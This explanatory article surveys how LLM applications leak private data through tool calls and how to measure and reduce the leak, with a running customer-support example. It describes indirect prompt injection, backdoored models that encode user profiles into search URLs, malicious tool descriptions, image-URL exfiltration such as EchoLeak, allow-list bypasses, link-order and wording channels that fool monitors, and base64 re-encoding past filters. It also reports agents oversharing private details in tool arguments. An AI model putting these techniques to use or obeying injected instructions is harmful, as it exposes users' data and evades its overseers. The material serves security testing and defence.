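# How LLM applications leak information to attackers through tool calls: measuring the leak and reducing it

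## Tool calls, attackers and leaks: the background

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and produces a likely continuation. An LLM application is software built around such a model, for example a service that answers customers' emails, searches a company's files or writes and runs code. Most of these applications give the model some private information, and many also give it tools for fetching web pages, querying databases or sending messages. If the model writes part of the private information into a request to a tool, and an outsider can read that request or its result, the information has leaked, even if nobody broke into a server or stole a password.

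A model's context is the text it works from at any moment. The application assembles this text and sends it to the model as one sequence. It usually opens with the developer's instructions (the system prompt) and descriptions of the available tools, followed by the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, any documents or stored memories the application has looked up, and the results of earlier tool calls.

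For example, a company's support staff might use an assistant whose context holds one customer's record: a name, an email address, an account number and a note about a disputed payment. The assistant has two tools, one that fetches web pages and one that posts data to a web address. An employee asks it to summarise a web page where somebody has written about the dispute. This example is simple enough to reason about completely, and it includes everything a leak requires.

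### How a tool call works

A tool call is a structured request that the model writes, consisting of the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, divides the process into five steps. In the support assistant they run as follows:

1. The application sends the model the context, including a definition of each tool: its name, a description and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types.
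2. The model replies with a tool call instead of prose. It names the fetch tool and gives the page's address as the argument.
3. The application reads this request, and its own code fetches the page.
4. The application adds the text of the page to the context and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model writes the summary, or else another tool call, in which case the application goes round the loop again.

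The model never runs anything, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* emphasises. It only produces text, which other software acts on. Usually this software belongs to the application's developer. For some tools, such as Anthropic's web search and web fetch, the provider's servers run the calls, and they may run several before the application receives anything. Developers have an obvious place to inspect each call before it runs if their own code executes it, but often have none if the provider's code does.

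The model writes a tool call's arguments using its whole context, including the customer record. A schema that requires an address to be a string still allows that string to contain an account number. OpenAI's guide advises developers to use code, rather than the model, to fill in arguments whose values the application already knows. OpenAI recommends this to make calls more reliable, but it also removes a place where private text could end up.

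The fourth step matters just as much, because the application adds the web page to the context that already holds the customer's record. The model then writes its next call with both the record and text written by a stranger in its context.

### Indirect prompt injection

Those words may include instructions. In 2022, developers began to use the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit the practice of combining trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single prompt. Early work mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered attacks by someone other than the user. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that an attacker places in content the model will later read, and they demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion engines and their own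 test applications.

An attacker can deliver planted instructions passively, for example by publishing a page and waiting for a search to retrieve it, or actively, for example by emailing a person whose assistant reads the inbox. An attacker can also trick users into pasting the text themselves. Greshake and colleagues noted that the text need not be visible to a human reader, and that it can make a model with access to tools use them to report back to the attacker.

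In the support assistant example, the page about the dispute might contain an instruction for any AI system that reads it to send the customer's details to a certain address. If the model then writes a tool call to do so, the application executes it, without any of the software malfunctioning.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance which part of a request is command and which part is data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this defence isn't available for language models, because they don't treat commands and data differently and only predict the next token from all the tokens so far. He therefore describes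 the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged party may always be able to manipulate into acting on its behalf.

Developers label the parts of a context with special markers that show where the system prompt, the user's message or a tool's result begins. Providers train their models to give these parts different authority. Such labels are good practice but create no hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

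*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence about why prompt injection works. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to recognise the role from the model's internal activity, so the classifiers could learn only from the markers. In a real conversation, text written in the style of a model's private reasoning still registered as reasoning, at about 85%, even inside markers that labelled it as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send data out, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

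An experiment on GPT-4o, now an old model, supports the same conclusion. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, gave the model a secret, a policy against disclosing it and a web page with injected instructions worded as routine data handling. The model leaked the secret in 31.9% of trials with the policy and 38.1% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. So the model followed the injected instructions as though they were part of its task, and they had no refusal to overcome.

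In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) state as a theorem that no method can always tell trusted text from untrusted text using the model's representations alone, unless the two never produce the same representation. A model converts each token into a vector, and the word "send" becomes the same vector whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Training also covers only finitely many phrasings. They conclude that nothing inside the model can guarantee that merely re-encoding untrusted text will never change which tool calls the model writes.

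The theorem has three limits. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it for the deeper parts of the network, where the surrounding text alters the vectors and the model forms the tool call. The theorem rules out only a perfect guarantee, so failures could still be very rare. It also does not cover systems in which software outside the model decides whether each tool call may go ahead.

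The success rate of prompt injection varies widely. When Ye and colleagues tested models in an agent task, ordinary injections succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on all but one. But OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories, and reproduces an email from 2025 that worked half the time in testing. OpenAI also wrote, in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

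### Three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions an application must meet before an injected instruction can leak private data: access to that data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Simon Willison, a software developer, has catalogued dozens of such attacks on commercial products. The rule is meant for people who combine tools from different suppliers, since no single vendor can see the whole combination.

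The support assistant meets all three conditions. Without the customer record, the attacker who wrote the page has nothing to gain. If the assistant reads only pages that the company wrote, the attacker cannot insert an instruction. Without the fetch and post tools, the assistant cannot send the record to the attacker's server. OpenAI uses a related scheme from conventional security, in which an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context).

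Counting the tools is not a reliable way to check the conditions, because one tool can satisfy two of them. A fetch tool brings in untrusted text and also sends out the address it requests, which may contain private data. Willison (2026) made this observation about the fetch tool in Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns developers of the risk of data theft where untrusted input and sensitive data are both present. Anthropic's main precaution is to restrict which addresses the model may fetch, though its documentation says some risk remains.

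A developer can use the conditions to determine whether theft by injection is possible, but not how often it would succeed. The conditions also fit one kind of attacker better than others.

### Three attackers

The attacker in Willison's conditions writes content and waits for the model to read it. Rahman and Kim define this attacker precisely as someone who controls only the text of one web page, cannot edit the application's instructions or call its tools, and does not know the secret. Leaked information must reach a place where the attacker can read it, typically the attacker's own server.

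An attacker can also be a user of the application. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies one who types queries and reads whatever comes back, with no access to the model's weights or the system's internal logs. This attacker may know only the application's general purpose, or may also have worked out something about how it looks up records. The support assistant has no such attacker while only trusted staff use it. If the company opened it to the public, a customer could try to make it reveal somebody else's record without an injected web page. The record could then leak through the answer on the screen, or through any tool argument or tool result that the interface displays.

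The remaining attacker runs a tool or can watch its traffic. Many applications now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets anyone offer tools from their own server. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) assumes an attacker who controls every tool on such a server but not the model. *MindGuard* (2025) assumes an honest user, an honest but vulnerable application, and tool servers that may be honest or malicious. A malicious operator can put instructions into a tool's description or its results. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that the cloud provider's own command-line tool had returned error messages containing requests for AI agents to provide details of the user's computer and of their own instructions, although there is no evidence that any agent complied.

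A tool's operator can also obtain data without injecting anything, because the model sends arguments to the tool in normal use. If the model copies more of the customer's record into a request than the task requires, the operator receives the excess. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in its catalogue of attack techniques, covers both malicious tools and legitimate tools that an attacker misuses through injection.

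For the support assistant, the positions compare like this:

| Attacker | Controls | Can read |
|---|---|---|
| Author of content | The text of the page to be summarised | Requests that reach the author's own server |
| User of a public version | The questions put to the assistant | The reply, and any tool arguments or results on the screen |
| Operator of a tool | The tool's description and its results | Every argument sent to that tool |
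| Observer of a tool's traffic | Nothing | Whatever part of the traffic is visible |

### Exposure and leakage

In all of these cases the customer's record is in the context before any leak occurs, and its presence there is not itself a leak. Huang and colleagues separate two quantities that people often confuse. Internal exposure is the set of private items that the application has selected into the model's working context. External leakage is the set of private items that an attacker can recover from what the attacker can see. Exposure makes leakage possible, but the attacker may recover none of the items, only some of them, or a paraphrase.

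Huang and colleagues found that exposure and leakage can differ widely. In one experiment, an application with a tool drew two private records into its context for each query, and the researchers ran 150 trials for each combination of model and channel. When the queries were designed to extract the records, at least one private item leaked in between 27% and 100% of trials. When the researchers removed the extraction cues but kept the structure of the task, the share fell to between 0% and 7%. Exposure had hardly changed, because the application still selected private records for every query. In the worst case, ten of 150 trials leaked private data that nobody had asked for. Leaks this rare are of little use to an attacker who writes a web page, but they could matter a good deal to one who watches a tool all day.

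Whether text counts as a leak depends on who can read it. If the support assistant has the whole record in its context and writes a harmless summary, exposure is complete but leakage is zero. If it posts the account number to the page author's server, or fetches a URL on that server that contains the number, one of the record's four items has leaked. If it uses the same tool to post the same text to the company's own ticketing system, nothing has leaked, because the page's author can't read it there.

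Some published definitions of a leak differ from this one. Rahman and Kim count a leak when the secret appears in data posted to any host except a single trusted one, or in the reply to the user. Both violate their policy, but an attacker who writes a web page cannot see an honest user's screen. They also chose a secret with no legitimate use in the task, so any outgoing call that contains it is easy to judge. Calls containing a customer's record are harder to judge, because the assistant has to send some of the record to some places to be useful.

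## Listing the channels an attacker can observe

A leak depends on who can read the text, so a test has to start by listing every channel, meaning every point where someone outside can see something the model wrote. Many evaluations look only at the final reply, but an application with tools can send private data out in a tool call and then give the user a harmless answer.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists seven channels to check: the final reply, messages between agents, tool arguments, tool results, stored memory, logs, and files the application produces. Its large-scale tests, 4,979 runs of five models from 2024, covered the final reply, messages between agents and stored memory. Where several agents shared the work, private data that the task did not need appeared in the final reply in 27.2% of runs. In another 41.7%, it appeared only in the agents' messages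 or shared memory. Data in these internal channels is exposed, but it counts as external leakage only if an outsider can read them, so the combined 68.9% does not measure how often attackers obtain data. The gap between 68.9% and 27.2% indicates how much an audit of replies alone would miss.

### How to make the list

The tester takes each tool in turn and answers four questions about it.

1. Who receives the arguments? The answer includes the tool's operator and everyone on the way there. For a web search, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, name the search provider, a proxy, a logging layer and a browser extension as places where an observer could sit.
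2. Who sees the result? The model does, and the interface may also display it to the user.
3. What does other software fetch automatically? Chat windows load images, and messaging programs fetch pages to build link previews.
4. What does the application log, store or share? Tickets, calendar entries, shared documents and the memory that a later session reads all belong here.

The last three questions apply to the final reply too, because the program that displays it may also send requests. If a destination passes the text on, the tester follows the text until it reaches a place that no outsider can read. Each entry should record who observes the channel, how much data one use can carry, and whether a person must click or approve something first.

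If the application uses a hosted model, the model's provider also receives the whole context. This transfer needs a separate review because the application's code sends the context whatever the model writes.

### Arguments sent to an attacker's server

A request to a server the attacker runs has the highest capacity of any channel. A web address can hold thousands of characters, and the body of a POST request can hold far more, so a single call can carry an entire customer record.

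In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this channel with an assistant that automatically previews any web page a user mentions. The preview puts the page's title, description and text into the context. The researchers also placed a secret in the context for the attacker to steal, and the user always asked for a summary of the page. They varied where on the page the injected instruction was (title, description, body or link text), whether the assistant reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it was instructed to send the secret in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times and recorded what arrived at the attacker's server.

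The server received a request in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of these successful attacks, the answer on the user's screen contained nothing suspicious. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the assistant never contacted the server.

Asking for the secret in pieces made the attack less reliable. The server received something in 238 of 240 runs when the instruction asked for one request, and in 185 of 240 when it asked for four. The study's figures for how much of the secret got through are harder to use. For the split attack, the researchers report sensitive data in the first request in 26.3% of runs, but in the first three requests in only 15.8%. By their definition, the second figure cannot be lower than the first. They also don't report how often all four pieces arrived, which is what the attacker needs to know.

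Lan and colleagues measured the 88% on one small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, with almost no system prompt and the secret in plain view, so it is not an estimate for a current product. Most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested resisted ordinary injections almost every time. The gap between what the user saw and what the server received is more likely to carry over to current products, because the model writes its tool calls and its answer separately.

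The attack came in through the preview, but the data left through a web request that the model wrote, so the list needs separate entries for the preview and the request tool.

An attacker who supplies the model doesn't need the web page. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, describe an attacker who fine-tunes an open model, hides a backdoor in it and offers it for download as a specialist assistant. They trained three models to react to ordinary words from a subject, such as the names of livestreaming programs. When those words appear in a question, the model reads the user's stored profile and writes what looks like a search request, with the profile encoded in the address. The encoding hides the user's name from anyone who scans the request for it.

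In every combination of model, subject and trigger, the backdoored model wrote this pair of calls for more than 94% of the questions containing the trigger words. With triggers of two or more words, it did so for at most 0.3% of unrelated questions, and its scores on a general test fell by less than 1%. An organisation that tested the model on ordinary tasks would therefore have little reason to suspect it.

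Zhang and Pei also estimate that an attacker could collect about eight of ten profile fields over five turns of conversation. They calculated this figure instead of observing it, and they call it an upper bound because it assumes the user keeps answering. Their printed formula gives only five to six fields when used with the success rates they report.

### Tools that an attacker publishes

The operator of a malicious tool receives its arguments directly. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, set out three conditions for such a tool to obtain an agent's context:

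- the agent chooses the tool;
- the agent passes its context as arguments;
- the tool's code sends those arguments to the attacker.

Forwarding a tool call's arguments to an attacker takes only ordinary code. The model decides which tool to call and what to put in the arguments, partly from the tool's name and description. Earlier attacks focused on getting the attacker's tool chosen. Jia and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an LLM to write names and descriptions that would also get the agent to put its context in the arguments. The reward was zero if the agent ignored the tool, and otherwise one point plus a score for how closely the arguments reproduced the context. The resulting descriptions present the context as something the tool needs to work correctly, rather than ordering the agent to hand over data.

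The main test used 200 simulated users whose agents ran Qwen-3-8B, the same model that the agents had used during training. The results differed by type of context:

| Context the attacker wanted | Agent chose the malicious tool | What the arguments contained when it did |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 92% | Nearly exact copy (similarity 0.99) |
| Conversation history | 89% | Close copy (similarity 0.85) |
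| List of installed tools | 86% | 65% of the tool names |

The similarity score is based on word-level edits, and a score of 1 means the texts are identical. The right-hand column excludes users whose agents did not choose the tool. If those users count as zero, the attacker obtained about 56% of the tool names overall.

An agent can call an attacker's tool without passing it much of the context. With ToolHijacker, an earlier method that Jia and colleagues adapted for comparison, agents chose the attacker's tool for 69% of users in the tool-list test, but the arguments then held only 29% of the names. Counting how often an agent calls a suspicious tool will therefore overestimate some leaks, so testers also need to read the arguments.

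The attack also worked on models it had not been trained against, though less often. Agents running GPT-5.1 chose the malicious tool for between 67% and 85% of users, depending on the type of context. In a separate trial, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose it from a set of 20 tools in 22 of 100 cases. All these figures assume that the user has already installed the tool, and getting it installed is a real hurdle for the attacker. Detectors are little obstacle, since the four that Jia and colleagues tried passed at least 97% of the malicious descriptions as harmless.

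### Arguments sent to an honest third party

Even a search company that does nothing wrong receives every query the application sends, and anyone who can read the company's logs can see those queries too. A single query reveals little information, but an observer can combine many of them to learn more.

Gurung and colleagues give the example of a research agent working for a shop called Lee's Market. The agent searches the web twice for the shop's traffic growth in 2020, then finds the answer, 15%, in a private document. It needs that number for its next question, so it includes it in its third query. No single query states the private fact, but someone who reads all three in order can infer that the shop's online traffic grew by 15% in 2020.

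To measure this effect, they built 1,001 research tasks, most of which alternate between a company's private documents and the public web. A second LLM, acting as the observer, saw only the agent's web queries, in order. It tried to work out what the agent was researching, answer questions about the private documents, and state facts from them unprompted. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, as the agent, the observer got at least one private answer or fact wholly or partly right in 34.0% of tasks. Training the agent only to answer more questions correctly increased the leakage.

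Gurung and colleagues describe the setting as a stress test because the tasks force the agent to use private answers in later searches and the observer sees every query. The leak rate will be lower for most applications. But a detector would find no attacker here, because the agent leaks while doing what its user asked. The list should therefore treat a third party's whole query log as the channel, and count the number of queries kept as part of its capacity.

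### Addresses that software fetches automatically

To show an image, a chat window requests it from the address given in the text. If the model has written private data into that address, the request sends the data to the image's host. The user doesn't have to click anything and the model doesn't need a web tool, so even an application without tools can have this channel.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack, based on the account by its discoverers at Aim Labs. The attacker emailed an employee instructions worded as normal business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the application retrieved this email along with internal documents, and the model wrote a reply containing an image address with sensitive data in it.

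Two safeguards should have stopped the request. Copilot removed external links from replies, but its filter missed one way of writing them. The page also had a content security policy, which limits the servers a browser may load material from. The policy blocked unknown servers but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address given to it, and this service passed the request on to the attacker.

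Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence of real attacks. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's record of the flaw, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. A later Microsoft advisory, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, also says that Microsoft has fully mitigated the flaw it describes and that customers don't need to do anything. Fixes like these arrive without a new version to install, so testers should date their results.

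An attacker may be able to read data sent to a destination on an application's allow-list, the fixed list of destinations to which it may send anything. Willison describes several products with this flaw in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and an attacker's form can store data sent in a web address. Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which researchers then registered. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could reach Anthropic's own servers, so an injected instruction could make it upload files there using the attacker's account key. Superhuman and Salesforce fixed their flaws. In the list of channels, the observer is therefore whoever controls the account or form at the destination, who may not be the domain's owner.

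### Echoed results

In the return channel, the private text comes from the tool. The support assistant has no database tool, but a public version might have one that looks up customers, and its interface might show each result in a side panel. If a stranger's question leads the model to look up the wrong customer, the panel displays everything the database returned, which can be much more than the model would have put in a reply.

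Huang and colleagues test the echoed return as a separate channel. It helps to note whether the application's code displays the tool's result directly or the model repeats it. Once the model has made the call, code that displays the result directly leaks the same amount whichever model is used, but if the model repeats the result, the leak depends on what the model includes.

### Writes to shared documents and inboxes

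When a tool writes to a ticket, a shared document or an inbox, everyone with access can read the text, including people who gain access later. This channel can carry whole documents, and opening the message can trigger an automatic fetch.

In 2026, the security company PromptArmor found both effects in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with a user's email, Teams messages and files. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that the agent asked for approval before messaging other people, but not before messaging its own user. PromptArmor hid a prompt injection in a skill, a file of instructions that users can add to the agent. The agent then retrieved download links for the user's files and sent the user a Teams message with those links inside image addresses. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker.

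Anyone who has one of these links can download the file without signing in. A short link can therefore expose a document of any size, so a tester who counts only the characters sent would badly underestimate the leak.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, but five trials are too few to rule out a true success rate of about one half. PromptArmor calls the problem a risk of the product's design, not a specific bug. It reports no fix, only settings that let administrators restrict downloads. These restrictions also interfere somewhat with normal use.

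Microsoft did mitigate a separate flaw in the same product, described in PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*. The service that copied files in and out of the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent runs code, had internet access and accepted any address. A malicious script in a skill could therefore use the service to send data out and receive commands, and the script kept running after the user pressed stop. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed the mitigation on 19 August.

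A list based only on the agent's tools would probably have missed this file service. A tester can catch such omissions by recording all network traffic during an ordinary session and looking for requests that don't match any channel on the list.

### Order, wording, timing and size

The order in which a model follows links can leak private data even if no message contains that data. The chat version of Claude could fetch only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. Willison reports that Ayush Paul got around this restriction with a website that already had a link for each letter. Instructions on the site led Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following links in order, which revealed them to Paul. Anthropic has since stopped the fetch tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

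A choice among *n* links carries at most log₂ *n* bits. With 26 links, that is about 4.7 bits, or one letter per fetch. A site with ten links on each page could collect a nine-digit account number in nine fetches.

The choice between two acceptable wordings can also carry a bit. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that reads incident records and tells another agent where to send each one. Each record also contains a private yes-or-no fact that the task does not need. A compromised agent leaks this fact by drafting up to 16 normal messages and sending the first one that decodes to the correct answer under a public rule. If each draft has an even chance of matching, all 16 fail only about once in 65,000 messages.

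In 8,192 test rounds, the receiver recovered the private bit every time. Incidents went to the right place 98.60% of the time, compared with 98.90% for an honest sender. General-purpose monitors did no better than chance at telling the two senders apart. A monitor that knew the selection rule did somewhat better on single messages and did well when it could examine 16 messages together, but Pandey and colleagues also constructed a sender that this monitor could hardly detect. If the application reduces each message to a fixed format containing only the destination, almost none of the private information remains.

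This experiment used a small model on an artificial task, with a sender built to leak, so it does not measure how often an ordinary application leaks private facts through its choice of words. At one bit per message, leaking the nine-digit account number would take about 30 messages. This is impractical for an attacker whose service the assistant contacts only once, but feasible if the assistant contacts it every day.

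Encryption hides what a request contains, but a network observer can usually still see when it was sent, roughly how long it is and which server it went to. Looking up a server's name can reveal that name before any request is sent, so data hidden in the name may escape even if the application blocks the request. Lan and colleagues did not test timing or name lookups, so the capacity of these channels is listed here as unknown.

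### The list for the support assistant

Suppose that the support assistant's chat window displays images, that staff also use the post tool to update the company's ticketing system, and that an outside supplier stores the logs of tool calls. The customer's record has four short items, so it fits easily into one web address.

| Channel | Who can observe it | What one use can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Address given to the fetch tool | Owner of the requested site | The whole record |
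| Data given to the post tool | Whoever controls the account at the destination | The whole record and anything else in the context |
| Update to the ticketing system | Staff with access, the system's supplier, and anyone who receives the ticket by email | The whole record |
| Image address in the summary | Host of the image, without a click | The whole record |
| Link address in the summary | Host of the link, after a click | The whole record |
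| Text of the summary, and any tool results on the screen | The employee, or a stranger in a public version | Everything displayed |
| Logs of tool calls | Company engineers and the logging supplier | Every argument |
| Choice of the next link to fetch | Owner of the site | log₂ *n* bits for *n* links |
| Wording of a message | Its recipient | At least one bit |
| Time and size of requests | Owner of the site and network operators | Unknown |

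The employee's browser sends the image request, so a test that records only tool calls would miss it.

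## How generated text and code lower or raise what gets out

A channel's capacity is the most that one use can carry, but a model rarely fills it. The model sometimes leaves out data that an attacker asked for and sometimes sends data that nobody asked for. How much gets out therefore depends on the step where the model generates text or code from the private context to produce the visible output.

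### The ceiling set by the context

Information theory limits what this step can reveal. Let *S* be the secret, *X* everything in the model's context and *Y* everything the attacker can see. The mutual information *I*(*S*; *X*) is the number of bits by which reading *X* reduces uncertainty about *S*. If the secret can affect the output only through the context, then

*I*(*S*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *X*).

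This is the data-processing inequality. The output adds no information about the secret for someone who already has the context, so the two together carry *I*(*S*; *X*) bits about it. That total also equals *I*(*S*; *Y*) plus whatever the context adds for someone who already has the output. Since that added information can't be negative, the output carries at most as much information about the secret as the context does.

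Suppose the account number in the support assistant's customer record has nine random digits, which is 29.9 bits. If the application puts only the last four digits in the context, the context contains 13.3 bits about the number. However the model translates, encodes or rephrases those four digits, the attacker still has 100,000 equally likely possibilities for the other five.

The inequality fails if the secret can reach the output by another route. The model may have memorised the number in training, or a second tool call may read the full record. *X* must then include these sources too. An attacker may also have other information, such as a stolen customer list to match the four digits against, in which case the inequality limits only what the output adds to that information.

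*AgentSecBench* (2026) applies a version of the inequality to applications that remove unauthorised data before the model reads anything. Beyond the disclosures that the policy permits, the output can reveal no more about the secret than the filtered context does. If the filtered context reveals nothing beyond those disclosures, the leak is zero whatever the model writes. A warning in the prompt gives no such guarantee, because the secret is still in the input.

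A developer can also restrict tool calls after the model generates them. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) considers a program that reduces each call to one of |*D*| permitted operations or a refusal. Each call then has |*D*| + 1 possible outcomes and carries at most log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits, or about 1.6 bits for the support assistant's two tools. However, this bound covers only the choice of operation. A permitted fetch request can still hold the whole record in its address, so the bound protects the customer only if the program also fixes the arguments.

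Generation can't push the leak above this ceiling, so it can "raise" leakage only relative to a baseline. A useful baseline is a fixed program that does the same job. To fetch the page, that program would send the address the employee supplied, which contains nothing from the customer's record. The model leaks more than the program if it adds part of the record to the address.

The model can also fetch more private data first, which increases the maximum that can leak. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan et al., 2026) points out that this happens silently with MCP servers. The application puts whatever the server's local code returns into the model's context, including values never meant to leave the machine.

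### What a model leaves out

Now suppose the page instructs the assistant to post the customer's record to its author's server. A program that obeyed would send all four items. The model may send less:

- It refuses and writes no call, so nothing leaves.
- It posts the note about the disputed payment but omits the name, email address and account number, so one item of the four leaves.
- It posts a summary which mentions only that a customer disputes a payment. The author probably knew that already.
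- It forgets a required argument, and the application rejects the malformed call.

Huang and colleagues ran two versions of their tool experiment to isolate the effect of generation. The deterministic version showed that an attacker could in principle recover the private records from both the argument and the echoed result. The version with an LLM measured how much of this leakage remained. In one transcript, the context held a negotiation code and a payout passphrase, and the query was a demand for the tool's full raw output. The model replied that it had retrieved the records and redacted the secret values, so the attacker got neither secret despite complete exposure.

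A malformed call protects less than a refusal because many applications return the error to the model, which can then correct the call. The rejected call may also already be in a log.

Low leakage can also result from a failure to do the task. Baek, Noh and colleagues had agents summarise a software project's issues and redact anything sensitive (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). One agent read only the issues' titles. The LLM judge rated this as safe because no secrets reached the summaries. A human reviewer disagreed because the agent had never opened the text it was supposed to redact. A more capable model would have opened that text and might then have leaked secrets from it.

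### What a model adds to ordinary requests

An employee might ask the assistant to look up how long customers have to dispute a card payment. A web search for this needs only a few general words. If the model adds a customer's name and payment details to the query, the search provider receives private data even though no one attacked the system.

*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested this kind of oversharing with 20 everyday requests that contained personal information. For each request, Li and Xu marked in advance which facts the tools needed. They used three models that are now old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls included at least one private item the tool didn't need.

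One request was for the weather near a cardiology appointment. The weather service needed only the city, but it received the street address and the words "cardiology appointment at 2pm". When the user wanted to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's severe anxiety and panic attacks.

These percentages count any call that contains at least one unneeded item. The models passed on between 35% and 41% of all the unneeded items they could have sent, or about one per call. Because Li and Xu wrote the requests to give the models something to overshare, the rate across all of an assistant's traffic would be lower.

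Newer models also share too much in tool calls. In *ArguShield*, Fu and Fu (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. They labelled each value that a model might copy into a tool call as one to send, confirm with the user first, or withhold. The models completed 96% of the tasks but sent about 80% of the values that they should have confirmed or withheld.

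Telling models to leave out private data can reduce leaks, but it can also lower task success. In Fu and Fu's study, the violation rate fell to 8% or less with a privacy instruction, but task success fell to between 48% and 87%, presumably because the models also left out values that the tools needed. The older models in Li and Xu's study still overshared in 36% to 76% of calls after a similar instruction.

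Li and Xu blame the models' tendency to be helpful, which favours including everything that might be relevant, but they didn't test this explanation. Tool design also contributes. Fu and Fu cite a survey of 2,344 tool specifications in OpenAI's GPT ecosystem, in which 36.9% had at least one loosely defined text field, such as "notes" or "context", that accepts anything the model puts in it.

Whether a value is necessary depends on which tool receives it. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents this with a table that has a row for each private fact and a column for each tool. A cell contains 1 if the tool needs the fact and 0 if it doesn't. In the support assistant's table, the account number would have a 1 under the ticketing system and a 0 under the fetch tool. A filter that blocked account numbers for every tool would keep them from the fetch tool, but it would also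 withhold them from the ticketing system, which needs them.

Hu and colleagues compared nine agents' tool calls with such tables. On 1,150 synthetic business workflows, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the task, but between 19 and 28 on a combined score for over-disclosure, where zero is ideal. Tickets were among the worst places for over-disclosure. The agents included a forbidden fact in 51% of the opportunities to do so in tickets, and in 35% of those in handoffs to another team.

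For the support assistant, some of this oversharing would be an external leak, because the ticketing system's supplier can read the tickets.

Running the model on the user's own hardware doesn't prevent oversharing. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls*, a conference talk by Shabista, Gupta and Raunak (2026), gave the example of a local assistant that looks up the weather at the user's doctor's office and sends the exact coordinates to an outside service. They reported that most tool calls from their prototype smart-home assistant leaked something sensitive, but the results are preliminary and they gave no figures.

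### Injected steps, new encodings and combined facts

An injected instruction can raise both the ceiling on leakage and the amount actually sent. If the assistant also had a tool for looking up old correspondence, the page might contain an instruction to retrieve the customer's earlier emails "for completeness" and post everything to the page author's server. The lookup would raise the ceiling, and the post would send far more than the fixed program would. Lan and colleagues found that the visible answer usually looks normal, so the employee might notice nothing.

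Re-encoding can get information past a filter, although it doesn't add any. The model might write the account number in words, in reverse or in base64, a common way of representing data as letters and digits. A filter that searches for the original nine digits would miss it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes hiding encoded data in web addresses and in lookups of server names.

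The attacker can also choose the encoding. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives the example of asking a model to output 0 if the first digit of a secret code is even and 1 if it is odd. The answer is a single character that carries at most one bit and doesn't look private.

Combining sources can reveal something that no single source contains. Suppose the page's author complains about the company under a nickname and mentions the date and amount of the payment. The customer's record lists the same date and amount next to a real name. If the assistant searches the web for the nickname and the real name together, the search provider learns who wrote the complaint. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, since the context contained both the complaint and the record, but a fixed program wouldn't have combined them.

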